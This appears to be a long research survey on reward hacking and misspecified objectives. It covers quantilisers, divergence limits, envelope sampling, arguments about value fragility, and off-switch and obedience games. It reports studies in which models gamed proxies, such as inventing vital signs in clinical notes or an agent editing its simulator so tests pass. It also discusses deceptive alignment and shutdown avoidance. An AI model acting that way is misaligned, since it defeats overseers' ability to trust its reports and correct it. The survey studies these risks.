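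To look for this in practice, the researchers had the language model Mixtral play a teacher and rewarded it for positive-sounding replies from a simulated student. They limited its KL divergence from the original model to 10 or 20 nats (the unit for KL with natural logarithms) over a whole conversation of 256 tokens. With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned 0.5. Most of the KL divergence came from the first few silences, after which the original model was also likely to stay silent. Even with a limit of 10 nats, training made the teacher worse, and GPT-3.5 Turbo judged the original model's conversations better 84.7% of the time. The experiment supports the claim that switching to simple behaviour adds little KL divergence, but silence is much less harmful than the catastrophic strategies the theory allows.

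Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the imitator with a *pessimistic* one, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the person gives it. If one of those models is correct, the pessimistic imitator never overestimates how likely the person is to do something. A KL limit measured from it is then at least as strict as one measured from the person. The probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the robot asks for help. In theory these requests become rare, but nobody yet knows how to build a good approximation of the pessimistic imitator for a large language model.

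### Using the proxy's correlation with the true reward

If designers know how well the proxy tracks the true reward in ordinary behaviour, they can work out how far it is safe to optimise. *Correlated Proxies*, which defines hacking by comparing the optimised policy with a base policy, measures this tracking by the correlation *r* between the two rewards under the base policy. It measures the change in behaviour from the base policy to the optimised one by the *chi-squared divergence*, χ², which is the average of (new probability ÷ base probability − 1) over what the optimised policy does.

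Let *g* be the gain in proxy reward over the base policy. With both rewards measured in standard deviations under the base policy,

true gain ≥ (*g* − √(1 − *r*²) × √χ²) ÷ *r*

Gans's reward model, which scored three answers, has an *r* of 0.88. Always giving answer 1 has a χ² of 1.04 and a *g* of 0.97, so the bound guarantees a true gain of 0.55 standard deviations, or 0.09 on the scale of acceptability. The actual gain on that scale is 0.16. Always giving answer 3 has a higher *g*, 1.25, but the original model gives that answer only 2% of the time, so χ² is 49 and the bound is far below zero. Designers who maximise the bound will therefore correctly choose answer 1 over answer 3.

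A weak correlation makes the guarantee hard to use. The proxy gain cannot exceed √χ², and the bound is positive only if the gain exceeds a fraction √(1 − *r*²) of that maximum. This fraction is 48% when *r* is 0.88 and 95% when *r* is 0.3.

Chi-squared divergence is much stricter than KL divergence about rare events. A quantiliser with *q* = 0.1 makes no action more than ten times as likely, and it has a χ² of 9 and a KL divergence of 2.3. Other policies within the same limits can do far worse. If the trusted policy causes an accident one time in a million, the limits allow these probabilities:

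| Limit on the new policy | Highest possible chance of the accident |
|---|---|
| No action more than 10 times as likely | 0.001% |
| χ² of at most 9 | 0.3% |
| KL divergence of at most 2.3 | 20% |

Policies that take similar actions can still lead to very different situations, so it also matters which of the two designers compare. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step let glucose drift far outside the healthy range. *Correlated Proxies* therefore compares *occupancy*, meaning how often each policy reaches each situation and takes each action there. When a chatbot gives a single answer, comparing occupancy is equivalent to comparing actions.

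The researchers tested these limits in five settings. Three were the traffic, pandemic and diabetes simulations that Pan and colleagues used. In the fourth, a language model optimised a small reward model while a larger one represented the true reward. The fifth was a grid world where a robot waters tomatoes, but the proxy also rewards standing in a sprinkler that makes every tomato look watered. The table gives true reward, so higher is better.

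| Setting | Base policy | No limit | KL on actions | χ² on occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Diabetes (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

Unlimited optimisation caused a net loss in every setting, and the chi-squared limit turned each loss into a gain. However, these results use the best penalty strength for each setting, and finding it required the true reward. For the language model, the chi-squared limit was also only slightly better than KL.

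Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train a policy against the worst of all the true rewards that have a correlation of *r* with the proxy. They derive a sharper bound:

true gain ≥ *r* × *g* − √(1 − *r*²) × √(χ² − *g*²)

The total change in behaviour has size √χ², and a part of size *g* raises the proxy. By Pythagoras's theorem, a part of size at most √(χ² − *g*²) can then lower what the proxy doesn't measure. This raises the guaranteed gain for Gans's answer 1 from 0.55 standard deviations to 0.70. But the two bounds become positive at exactly the same point, so the sharper one guarantees larger improvements without showing that any more policies are safe.

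In five environments, the new method had better worst-case returns than the method from *Correlated Proxies*, roughly as expected from training on the worst case. If designers know that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, a second version uses that knowledge and shows which weights would do the most damage. Neither version provides any guarantee about situations the base policy never reaches, since the true reward there could be arbitrarily bad.

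### Checking the proxy where the optimiser will go

Designers have to estimate *r* from labelled examples, and ordinary examples can be misleading. In the quantiliser example, the correlation between the proxy and true value is 0.63 across all 1,000 plans. But most random samples of 100 plans miss the bad plan, and in those samples the correlation is 1.

Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, suggest spending the true labels on outputs that an optimiser might favour. Designers use these labels to correct an automatic judge before they train a model against it. The regret, which here includes the KL penalty, is then at most

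½ × optimisation pressure × coverage factor × variance of the judge's remaining error

Optimisation pressure is 1/β in the notation used above. The coverage factor is the largest ratio between an output's probability under a model that training might produce and its probability in the sample for labelling. If training could make an output appear 40% of the time but it makes up only 0.1% of the sample, the factor is at least 400.

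*Envelope sampling* minimises the worst possible coverage factor. For each output, the designers take the highest probability that any plausible optimised model would give it, then rescale these values to add up to 1. In practice, they can train a model against the uncorrected judge and sample from it, giving extra weight to its less likely outputs.

One experiment used trivia questions where the user had suggested a wrong answer. The starting model was wrong on 3.1% of them. The judge gave higher scores to answers that agreed with the user, so optimising for its score raised the error rate to 37.7%. After 256 labels on the starting model's own answers, the optimised model was still wrong more than 33% of the time. The same number of labels from envelope sampling reduced the error rate to 2.1%.

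In another experiment, a model wrote clinical notes for a judge that rewarded documented vital signs, such as blood pressure. The researchers used eight labelled notes to rewrite the judge's instructions. When those notes came from the starting model, 19.8% of the notes written after training contained at least three invented vital signs. When they came from envelope sampling, only 1.0% did, slightly below the starting model's 1.6%. Overall quality with envelope sampling rose from 0.651 before training to 0.658, so the method prevented harm but brought little improvement. A language model stood in for the physicians who would normally assess such notes.

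The theory assumes that the true reward and the corrected judge are both within a known distance of the original judge. Dandapanthula and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually cannot verify this.

### Giving uncertain rewards less weight

Designers can also reduce a reward's influence wherever they have reason to doubt it. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* gives the reward less weight in training as disagreement grows, either between several networks trained to predict long-term reward or between the people who score an action. In grid worlds and simulated walking tasks, this reduced reward hacking by up to 93.6%, though the human scorers were simulated.

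The method assumes that uncertainty limits the average size of the gap. That is plausible when errors come from too little data, because separately trained networks tend to guess differently about unfamiliar situations. The assumption fails when the models share a mistake, as similar reward models can. If the tray robot hides the broken cups, the whole household will score the trip highly.

### What designers need to know in advance

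| Method | What designers need to know |
|---|---|
| Quantiliser | a trusted distribution, its average harm, and a limit on hidden benefits |
| KL penalty | a tolerable starting policy, and that errors have light tails and are independent of true reward |
| Pessimistic imitation | a set of models of the trusted person that includes a correct one |
| Chi-squared limit | a base policy, and the proxy's correlation with true reward under it |
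| Worst case over correlated proxies | the same, plus a list of features for the linear version |
| Envelope sampling | how far the true reward can be from the judge's score, and some true labels |
| Uncertainty discounting | that people or networks disagree wherever the proxy is badly wrong |

Some of this can come from records of ordinary behaviour. A delivery company may know how much its drivers break in a year, which makes a quantiliser's ceiling fairly easy to calculate. But if the average harm comes mostly from a kind of disaster that happens once in a million trips, a company with 10,000 recorded trips will probably have seen none and will set the ceiling far too low. The assumptions about light tails and disagreement are harder to check, because they concern outputs that the designers may never have seen.

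## Whether a highly capable agent turns any error into catastrophe

Designers may not want to limit optimisation, because doing so gives up some of what a capable robot could do. Some researchers argue that without such limits the size of the error in a robot's objective hardly matters, because a capable enough robot would turn almost any error into a catastrophe.

### The argument from fragile values

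The best-known version comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI. A future will contain almost nothing of worth, Yudkowsky (2009) claims in *Value is Fragile*, unless the goals that shape it have inherited human values reliably and in detail. Spelled out, the argument that Yudkowsky and later writers make has four premises:

1. Human values have many independent parts.
2. Any objective that people write or train will miss or distort some of them.
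3. A strong optimiser pushes whatever its objective misses to an extreme.
4. Those extremes are terrible for people.

Yudkowsky argues in *Complexity of value* that human preferences have many parts. He says that an AI that had to do the right thing without learning anything more from people would need preferences containing a large amount of data rather than a short formula.

Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that some error would remain even if the objective were perfect. A trained model falls short of the best possible one because its network can't represent every function, its training data are finite, and training stops before it finds the best settings. In practice, all three always cause some error, and mistakes in the objective add more.

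Yudkowsky illustrates the extreme cases with imagined minds that each lack one part of human value. A mind without boredom replays its single best experience forever. Another values the feeling of helping a friend but not the help itself, so it has the feeling forever without helping anyone. A third values everything except conscious experience, so it makes real discoveries but nobody is conscious to enjoy them. Yudkowsky writes, "A single blow and all value shatters," but allows that only some blows would do this.

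Yudkowsky argues that a clever machine need not find the repetition pointless, because it is pointless only by human standards. Evolution happened to give people a taste for novelty, but most possible maximisers would explore only until they stopped finding better options, then repeat the best one.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem on omitted attributes proves the claim about extremes under certain conditions, and the tray robot illustrates it. Suppose the robot's designers left out damage, so it counts only minutes and takes route C. Now suppose a stronger robot can also throw the tray down the stairwell, which takes practically no time and does 20 units of damage.

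| Route | Minutes | Damage | Robot's score | True utility | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | −10 | −10 | 0 |
| B | 6 | 1 | −6 | −11 | 1 |
| C | 2 | 4 | −2 | −22 | 12 |
| D (stairwell) | 0 | 20 | 0 | −100 | 90 |

The robot switches to D. Its regret rises from 12 to 90 and the net loss from 10 to 88, although the error in its weight on damage is unchanged.

### Missing values and slightly wrong ones

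In the stairwell example, the robot gives damage zero weight. It prefers route D to route C only if that weight is below 1/8, so a robot that cared about damage only a fortieth as much as the household does would leave the stairwell alone.

There is a more general limit. Suppose the robot's weight is *w*, somewhere between 0 and the true value of 5, and call minutes + 5 × damage the true cost of a route. If the best available route has a true cost of *m*, the robot counts that route as costing *m* or less, so whatever it picks also costs *m* or less by its own count. Its count can understate the true cost by a factor of 5/*w* at most. Therefore

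true cost of the chosen route ≤ (5/*w*) × *m*

With a weight of 4.5, the robot's route is never more than about 11% worse than the best one, however many new routes it learns to use. With a weight of 0.1, its route can be up to 50 times as bad as the best one, and with a weight of zero there is no limit. In this example, greater capability can make the harm from omitting a preference arbitrarily large, while the harm from a small error in a weight stays limited.

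Katja Grace (2022), a researcher at AI Impacts, makes a similar distinction in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*. Yudkowsky's examples all set some part of human value to zero, Grace points out, so they are weak evidence about smaller errors. By the same reasoning, human faces would be "fragile", because a face without a nose doesn't look like a face. Yet image generators trained on photographs almost never leave out the nose. A child drawing from memory might, and Grace thinks people make a similar mistake when they write down human values from memory and leave out boredom. Writing values down may have looked like the plan in 2009, but systems now learn from enormous numbers of examples. If they learn values as well as they learn faces, the result could be quite good.

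Grace also doubts that only one exact set of values would be acceptable. People disagree about values even after long reflection, and the same person might reach different conclusions depending on how the reflection went. An AI whose values fell within that range would be no worse, in expectation, than leaving the future to other people. The acceptable range may be wider still, since incentives keep many ill-intentioned people from doing much harm, though Grace expects incentives to work less well on more capable machines.

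One weakness of the comparison with faces is that an image generator produces typical faces, whereas a strong optimiser looks for whatever scores highest. The image that a face detector rates most face-like usually doesn't look much like a person. Large errors likewise appear when a robot optimises a reward model rather than imitating people. But a robot doesn't have to search for the highest score. A quantiliser, for example, picks from plans people might plausibly make, which makes it closer to the image generator.

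A learned objective can also give zero or almost zero weight to something people care about. If the household judges only what it can see, the tray robot may learn the right weight for visible damage and no weight for damage it hides. This objective is accurate on nearly every trip anyone has checked, but a robot that can drop the cups out of sight faces the same choice as the one that ignores damage. Grace's point about small errors holds if the errors are small everywhere, which the 2ε/(1 − γ) bound on regret also assumes. Data make errors small in the situations they cover, but may leave large errors in others.

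Grace concedes, as a further exception, that training might accidentally produce a system that understands its situation and pretends to have the intended goals until it is free to pursue other goals. Its real goals could be almost anything, so fitting the training examples well would not be evidence that its goals were close to human ones.

*On the fragility of values* argues that values are fragile while people are still trying to define them, but fairly robust once they are completely spelled out. Suppose somebody has written the right utility function *U*, and a mistake adds another function *W* whose value always lies between 0 and 1. By the earlier bound based on the largest and smallest gap, a robot that maximises *U* + *W* loses at most 1 unit of *U*. If 1 unit matters little, the outcome is still good.

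### How bad a different future would be

Even a large error may lead to a tolerable result. Armstrong imagines an AI that maximises a mixture of people's preferences and their pleasure, both of which they care about, with weight *q* on preferences and 1 − *q* on pleasure. With *q* at 5%, people are mostly content and get what they want where it doesn't make them unhappy. With *q* at 95%, they achieve nearly anything that doesn't make them miserable. These futures are very different, but Armstrong considers both adequate, along with everything in between. The risk of disaster appears only when *q* is near 0 or 1. With *q* close to 0, for example, people would be happy but have no say in anything.

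A critic asked why 5% isn't already too close to zero. If moving *q* from 100% to 5% halved the value of the future, and preferences turned out to be what mattered, the loss would be as bad as a 50% chance of extinction. Armstrong admitted that the boundary was vague. The example works only if each preference has some real influence on the outcome, and no particular percentage guarantees that.

Part of this disagreement is about the baseline. A future half as good as the best possible one involves enormous regret, but it could still be far better than the present, with no net loss. Yudkowsky makes a stronger claim than either side, that the future would be worth almost nothing, which is bad by any baseline. Armstrong's example counts against Yudkowsky's claim, but it does not show that the difference between adequate futures is small.

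### Whether trained systems maximise a fixed objective

An agent that maximises a utility function takes every opportunity to increase its utility. The argument that a highly capable agent turns any error into catastrophe depends on the agent behaving in nearly this way, because a robot that merely tends to deliver trays quickly may never look for the stairwell.

Grace calls a machine that pushes towards a goal without being a true maximiser a *pseudo-agent*. Perfect maximisation takes more computation than any physical system has, so every real agent is a pseudo-agent to some degree. The range runs from a thermostat, through a thermostat that also opens the windows, to one that builds a mining empire to pay for keeping the room at 68 degrees. Grace suggests that something built from a huge number of reflexes, such as "if in the hallway, move north", could reliably tidy a house without inventing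 a strange new way to do it.

Economic pressure may not favour the strongest maximisers. Customers want a machine that can work out how to reach a goal, but they have a reason to prefer weaker maximisers if strong ones do terrible things whenever the goal is slightly wrong. Grace notes that employers often prefer staff who follow rules to staff who advance the company's interests in unforeseen ways. Many useful goals may also be short-term. An agent that cares only about winning its current chess game has no reason to gather resources.

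Others expect agents to become more like maximisers because inconsistent preferences leave an agent worse off, and an agent that noticed this would repair its preferences. Grace doubts that the repairs would always work. For example, an agent might prefer apples to bananas, be indifferent between bananas and oranges, prefer oranges to pears, and prefer pears to apples. If it notices that it sometimes treats pears as just as good as oranges and decides to value them equally, its preferences still form a cycle.

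The main reply is that some goals are too hard to achieve by reflexes. If people want a disease cured and nobody knows how, any system that reliably cures it must find methods its designers never considered. This is true whether or not the system has an explicit utility function. Some of the new methods may involve gathering resources or misleading people, and the objective has to rule those out. The argument seems right for very hard goals, but it leaves open how many goals are that hard and whether people would check a proposed method before letting the machine use it.

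*Utility Engineering* (2025) tested how consistent language models are by having them choose between pairs of outcomes. Larger models' choices formed fewer cycles, and the probability of a cycle was below 1% for the largest. A single utility function also described larger models' choices better.

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) say that fitting a utility function to a fixed list of choices is a fairly easy test. They took statements from the same list and wrote seven versions of each, varying how much of one desirable property each version had. After checks, 100 sets of seven remained. They had models compare every version with 30 fixed statements, 20 times each. A consistent model should never choose a better version less often than a worse one. The table gives the share of seven-version comparisons in which this held.

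| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning helped at every size, but the largest model did worse than the middle-sized one. The test is strict because a single small dip in the six steps from worst to best counts as a failure. If dips were independent, a score of 74.3% would mean only about 5% of steps were dips. These models are far from choosing at random, but they also fall well short of the perfectly consistent agent in the argument.

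Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, looked at mistakes instead of preferences. They ran models on the same task at least 30 times in most experiments and split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

A model that always gives the same wrong answer has only bias, while one whose wrong answers vary from run to run also has variance. Steady pursuit of a wrong goal should produce bias. On science questions, coding tasks and safety questions, variance made up a larger share of the error when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Larger models were more consistent on easy questions but tended to be less consistent on the hardest ones, although that trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than like steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

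This is some evidence against the argument, but the models date from 2025, and the measure is the share of error that comes from variance. That share can rise while both kinds of error fall, as when a model's total error drops from 0.4 to 0.1 and the share from variance rises from 50% to 80%. An agent that pursued one wrong goal by a different route each time could also count as variable. Hägele and colleagues found that combining several attempts reduced the error from variance, so developers who want more reliable agents can remove some of it.

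However, Ajayi and colleagues regard inconsistency as a danger, because nobody can trust an agent whose choices in one situation are a poor guide to its choices in the next. Maier and colleagues accept that trained models don't satisfy their stated objectives, but still expect training for performance and autonomy to favour systems that preserve themselves and resist correction. They want a principled limit on optimisation because nobody can say in advance where more of it becomes harmful.

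Their argument doesn't show that every error leads to catastrophe, because an error that is never exactly zero can still be too small to matter. Designers can also sometimes find a safe point to stop optimizing, as Karwowski and colleagues showed for a proxy reward whose angle to the true reward has a known upper limit. Nobody knows such a limit for a large language model, so the practical worry remains.

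### How much a safe objective has to contain

Marklund and colleagues prove a formal version of the fragility argument. They consider objectives that score only outcomes, which they call *consequentialist*, rather than objectives that score actions, for instance by how closely the actions imitate a person's. They assume that the agent knows its environment and optimises the proxy perfectly.

Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe using two baselines. One is the *contemporary value*, the best that an uninformed policy can do. A humanoid robot controlled by an untrained network would probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but does little harm. The other is the *primordial value*, the best expected true reward from optimising a reward function that carries no information about the environment or the true reward. A superintelligent robot with a random objective would competently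 rearrange the world into something nobody wants. They take the primordial value to be close to zero and the contemporary value to be well above it.

A catastrophe is an expected true reward below some threshold *T*, which can lie anywhere between the two baselines. If *T* is near the upper baseline, any substantial net loss counts as a catastrophe, but if it is near the lower one, only an outcome about as bad as optimising a random objective does.

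In their energy grid example, the proxy counts power outages and checks whether the code passes simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. The agent loosens the limits to reduce shutdowns and edits the simulator so that the tests still pass. This puts the grid at risk of a catastrophic blackout. Designers could forbid this trick once they had seen it, but there are too many others to list. An agent acting at random would rarely get a code change accepted.

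Theorem 1 gives the least information about the true reward that a proxy must contain if the agent is to stay at or above *T*. Let *q* be the primordial value plus half its standard deviation. Call an outcome's *attainability* the average, over possible environments, of the highest probability with which a capable agent could bring it about, and let *a* be the largest attainability of any outcome. Then

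information in bits ≥ (1/*a*) × [*T* log₂(*T*/*q*) + (1 − *T*) log₂((1 − *T*)/(1 − *q*))]

The expression in square brackets is the KL divergence between a coin that lands heads with probability *T* and one that does so with probability *q*.

A simplified case shows where the two factors come from. Suppose every outcome is either safe, with a reward of 1, or unsafe, with a reward of 0, and that 1% of outcomes are safe. The outcomes are divided at random into a million groups, only one of which will be attainable, and the designers must fix the proxy before anyone knows which. The agent will choose the outcome in that group with the highest proxy score. For that choice to be safe half the time, the highest-scoring outcome must be safe in half of the million groups on average. Raising the chance of safety from 1% to 50% takes about 2.33 bits per group, so the proxy needs at least 2.33 million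 bits.

That is about 290 kilobytes, less than a typical phone photograph. A person's choice between two outcomes supplies at most one bit, so designers who relied only on such choices would need at least 2.3 million of them. This is 23 times as many as Gao and colleagues used for their reward models, but a large company could collect them.

The bound grows as *q* and *a* shrink. With *T* at 0.5:

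| *q* | *a* = one in a million | *a* = one in a billion | *a* = one in a trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.3 million bits | 2.3 billion | 2.3 trillion |
| 0.0001 | 5.6 million | 5.6 billion | 5.6 trillion |
| 0.000001 | 9.0 million | 9.0 billion | 9.0 trillion |

Dividing *a* by a thousand multiplies the bound by a thousand, but dividing *q* by ten thousand multiplies it by less than four. Lowering the threshold *T* from 0.5 to 0.1 reduces the first entry to about 208,000 bits.

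Marklund and colleagues expect far larger numbers for a real coding agent. They treat an outcome as the complete record of everything the agent will observe, including prompts, incoming data and logs, which might take terabytes to write down. Any particular record is very unlikely to be attainable, so the proxy would need to cover millions or billions of alternatives. At terabytes each, these would total millions or billions of terabytes, more than any designer could supply.

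The formula depends on how rare safe outcomes are, not on how long each one takes to describe. If one record in a million were safe, picking out a safe one would take only about 20 bits, however long the records were. For the expression in brackets to reach a terabyte, *q* would have to be around 2 to the power of minus 16 trillion. It could plausibly be that small if nearly all possible records are meaningless noise, because the share that makes sense shrinks exponentially with length. But a designer can rule out most of the noise with a short description, unless learning about one record reveals nothing about any other.

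### Whether one outcome is evidence about another

Theorem 1 assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so knowing how much people would hate one blackout gives no information about how much they would hate the same blackout a second later. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this as a limitation.

The assumption is false in the tray example, because one weight determines the true utility of every route, including routes nobody has thought of. A designer who knew the form of the utility function and that the weight was between 0 and 10 could specify the weight to three decimal places in 14 bits, which would be enough even for a trillion routes. Human values are surely far more complicated, but they also have a lot of structure, and a language model has already learned some of it from its training text.

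Theorem 2 allows for some structure in the rewards. The outcomes fall into known cells, where outcomes in the same cell have the same reward and different cells have independent rewards. The bound keeps its form, but *a* becomes the largest attainability of any cell. Reaching any outcome in a cell counts as reaching the cell, so *a* can be much larger and the bound much smaller.

Marklund and colleagues argue that a cell is usually no easier to reach than a single outcome. They assume that each policy leads to one definite outcome, and that in any given environment the outcomes in a cell are either all attainable or all out of reach. Under these assumptions, if *a* was one in a million before, it still is, and the bound doesn't change.

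The conclusion depends heavily on that second assumption. Suppose each cell contains a million outcomes, each independently attainable with probability one in a million. The chance that at least one is attainable is then about 63%. With *T* at 0.5 and *q* at 0.01, the bound falls from 2.3 million bits to 3.7.

Real outcomes probably lie between these extremes. If an agent can't prevent one blackout, it may well be unable to prevent similar ones. But "the grid keeps running safely" covers a great many records, and a capable agent could surely bring about some of them in most environments. Marklund and colleagues leave a fuller treatment to later work, and without it the theorem gives no reliable estimate of how much information a real objective needs.

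The theorem also assumes that what is attainable gives no information about what people want. But people have arranged much of the world to suit themselves, so an agent could learn a good deal about their preferences by observing it. Marklund and colleagues mention learning from the environment as one possible way to avoid the theorem's conclusion.

The result also doesn't apply directly to most AI systems in use. Developers typically stop training early and then freeze the model's parameters, and a frozen model isn't explicitly optimising its training objective. It might still behave as if it were, so the dispute over maximisers applies here too. Marklund and colleagues list the safety of frozen systems as an open question.

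### Goldilocks' Law

If the proxy contains too little information, a fully capable agent does worse than one that knows nothing. Marklund and colleagues prove that a limited agent can do better than both, a result they call *Goldilocks' Law*. Under this law, however few bits the designers can supply, some proxy within that budget lets the agent beat the contemporary value at some positive level of optimisation pressure.

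Their agent starts from an even mixture of the best uninformed policies and optimises the proxy under a KL penalty. Its optimisation pressure, λ, equals 1/β in the earlier notation.

The proof builds a proxy from a faint copy of the true reward, η × true reward, plus independent random noise. With a small enough η, the proxy contains as little information as one likes. As λ rises from zero, the noise has no effect on the average result at first, because it is as likely to favour a good policy as a bad one. The faint copy favours good policies every time. Expected true reward therefore begins to rise at a rate of

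η × average variance in true value among the starting policies

The law requires that variance to be above zero, since an agent can't improve its choice among policies that are all equally good.

The guaranteed improvement may be tiny. If half the starting policies are worth 0.2 and half 0.4, the variance is 0.01, and with η = 0.1 the expected reward initially rises by only 0.001 per unit of λ. The theorem doesn't establish how far designers can raise λ before the gains turn into losses. It also shows only that a helpful proxy exists. In Wahi's comparison of two proxies, one did harm as soon as the model had a second try, so even a little optimisation is unsafe with some proxies.

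Marklund and colleagues would prefer a remedy that doesn't sacrifice capability, and suggest letting the agent keep learning what people want after it starts work. In the simplified case, designers who fix the proxy in advance have to provide for a million groups of outcomes, but an agent that found out which group was attainable before asking people what they wanted would need only about 2.3 bits of information from them.

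## Robots that treat their model of preferences as uncertain

An agent that keeps asking people what they want has to treat its current model of their preferences as a guess. Russell expects this to make it safer in another way, because a robot that is uncertain of its objective has a reason to accept correction, including shutdown. If it were certain, it would have a reason to resist, since it can't achieve its objective once someone has turned it off. Turner (2022) proved in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* that in a broad range of environments, most reward functions have an optimal policy that avoids shutdown.

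### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) turned Russell's idea into a small model. A robot is considering an action worth *U* to a person. The person knows *U*, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot's objective is to do what is best for the person. It can act at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or announce the action and wait for the person to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

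A person who judges perfectly allows the action only when *U* is above zero. So

value of acting = average of *U*

value of waiting = average of max(*U*, 0)

Waiting can't be worse than the alternatives, because max(*U*, 0) is at least *U* and at least 0 in every case.

Suppose the tray robot has found a shortcut that is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. Acting has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. Waiting has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because the person blocks the shortcut whenever it is bad. Even if the robot is 99% sure the shortcut is good, waiting is slightly better, at 9.9 compared with 9.8 for acting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the robot strictly prefers to wait whenever it gives some probability to both a good and a bad outcome, so nobody has to program it to respect the switch.

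The result depends on the person's decision carrying information about *U*. If lightning disabled the robot at random, the robot would learn nothing about *U* and would try to avoid the lightning. The result also requires that asking not reduce utility. At 99% confidence, a delay that reduced utility by more than 0.1 would stop the robot from asking.

### A judge who makes mistakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. Designers would be reckless to let the toddler turn the car off.

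Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, point out that in a choice between two options, any kind of irrationality comes down to a probability of choosing the wrong one. Waiting is then worth

P(good) × P(person allows it) × average gain − P(bad) × P(person allows it anyway) × average loss

If the judge is wrong 10% of the time, waiting in the first shortcut example is worth 0.6 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.1 × 10 = 5.

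| Robot's confidence in the shortcut | Acting | Waiting for a perfect judge | Waiting for a judge who errs 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 8.9 |

When the possible gain and loss are equal, a robot that favours an action waits for the judge only if its confidence in the action is lower than the judge's reliability. If it is 99% sure of the shortcut, it acts without waiting, which is the right choice if its confidence is justified. If the shortcut is bad, nobody gets the chance to stop the robot, and it loses 10, whereas waiting would have lost 1 on average.

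Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a similar condition for a noisily rational person and a robot whose belief about *U* is normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ²:

advantage of waiting = σ² × (how strongly the person's decision responds to *U*) − |μ| × P(the person overrules the robot's best guess)

The second term is the value that would be lost if interruptions were random. As the robot becomes certain, σ² shrinks to zero and only that loss remains. Designers can't solve this by making the robot more uncertain than the evidence justifies. In the simulations, such a robot was more willing to wait but produced less value, and the value fell more steeply when the robot had more actions to choose from.

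Confidence also tends to grow as a robot learns. Once a robot has learned all it can from people, it has no further reason to defer to them, which researchers at MIRI call the problem of *fully updated deference*. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) gives the example of an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour and is unsure only about the colour. It has a reason to ask people which colour they prefer, but no reason to ask whether they want the paperclips.

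A robot that has correctly learned what people want does no harm by ceasing to defer to them, provided the truth is among the possibilities it considers. But the robot that watched inattentive waiters grew more certain of the wrong weight with every trip, so it would have become harder to correct without becoming more accurate.

### When the robot and the person see different things

The original game assumes that the person knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption. In its main example, a person wants an assistant to delete some files. The person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the code for the job is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely.

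| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person does best to refuse on version 1.0, where the average payoff is −1, and agree on version 2.0, where it is +2, for an overall average of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. They do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, which raises the average to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4. The person can then infer from being asked that the code is modern.

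The assistant thus decides without asking a perfectly rational person, because doing so benefits that person. Garber and colleagues prove that it never needs to do this if the person has all the information the assistant has, or if the assistant can tell the person everything it has observed. Partial versions of these remedies can make the assistant ask less often. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, showing the person the full version number instead of its first digit raises the average payoff from 1 to 4/3, but the assistant now asks about one type of code instead of both. In some other games, allowing the assistant one extra message changes it from always asking to almost never asking.

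These results assume that both sides understand the game and share the same payoffs. An outside observer would struggle to distinguish this assistant from one that skips the question because its model is wrong.

### Orders from a fallible person

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studied a robot that learns from a series of orders. In each round of the simulation, a person orders one of ten actions. Each action has ten features, and its reward is a weighted sum of them. The person knows the weights but is only noisily rational, so some orders are mistakes. The robot infers the weights from the orders so far, then takes the action with the highest estimated reward, whether or not the person ordered it.

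Milli and colleagues define the *autonomy advantage* as the average extra reward the robot earns compared with following every order. They prove that the best possible robot with a correct model never has a negative advantage, and that it obeys every order only if the person is perfectly rational. In the simulation, a robot using a simpler estimate obeyed less as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were right. Its advantage eventually became larger when the person made more errors, but took longer to build up.

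A robot whose list of features included irrelevant extras obeyed more often than one with the correct list, and it still reached the full advantage eventually. A robot whose list was missing features obeyed less often than it should have, and its advantage could be negative, meaning that people would have been better off with a robot that always obeyed.

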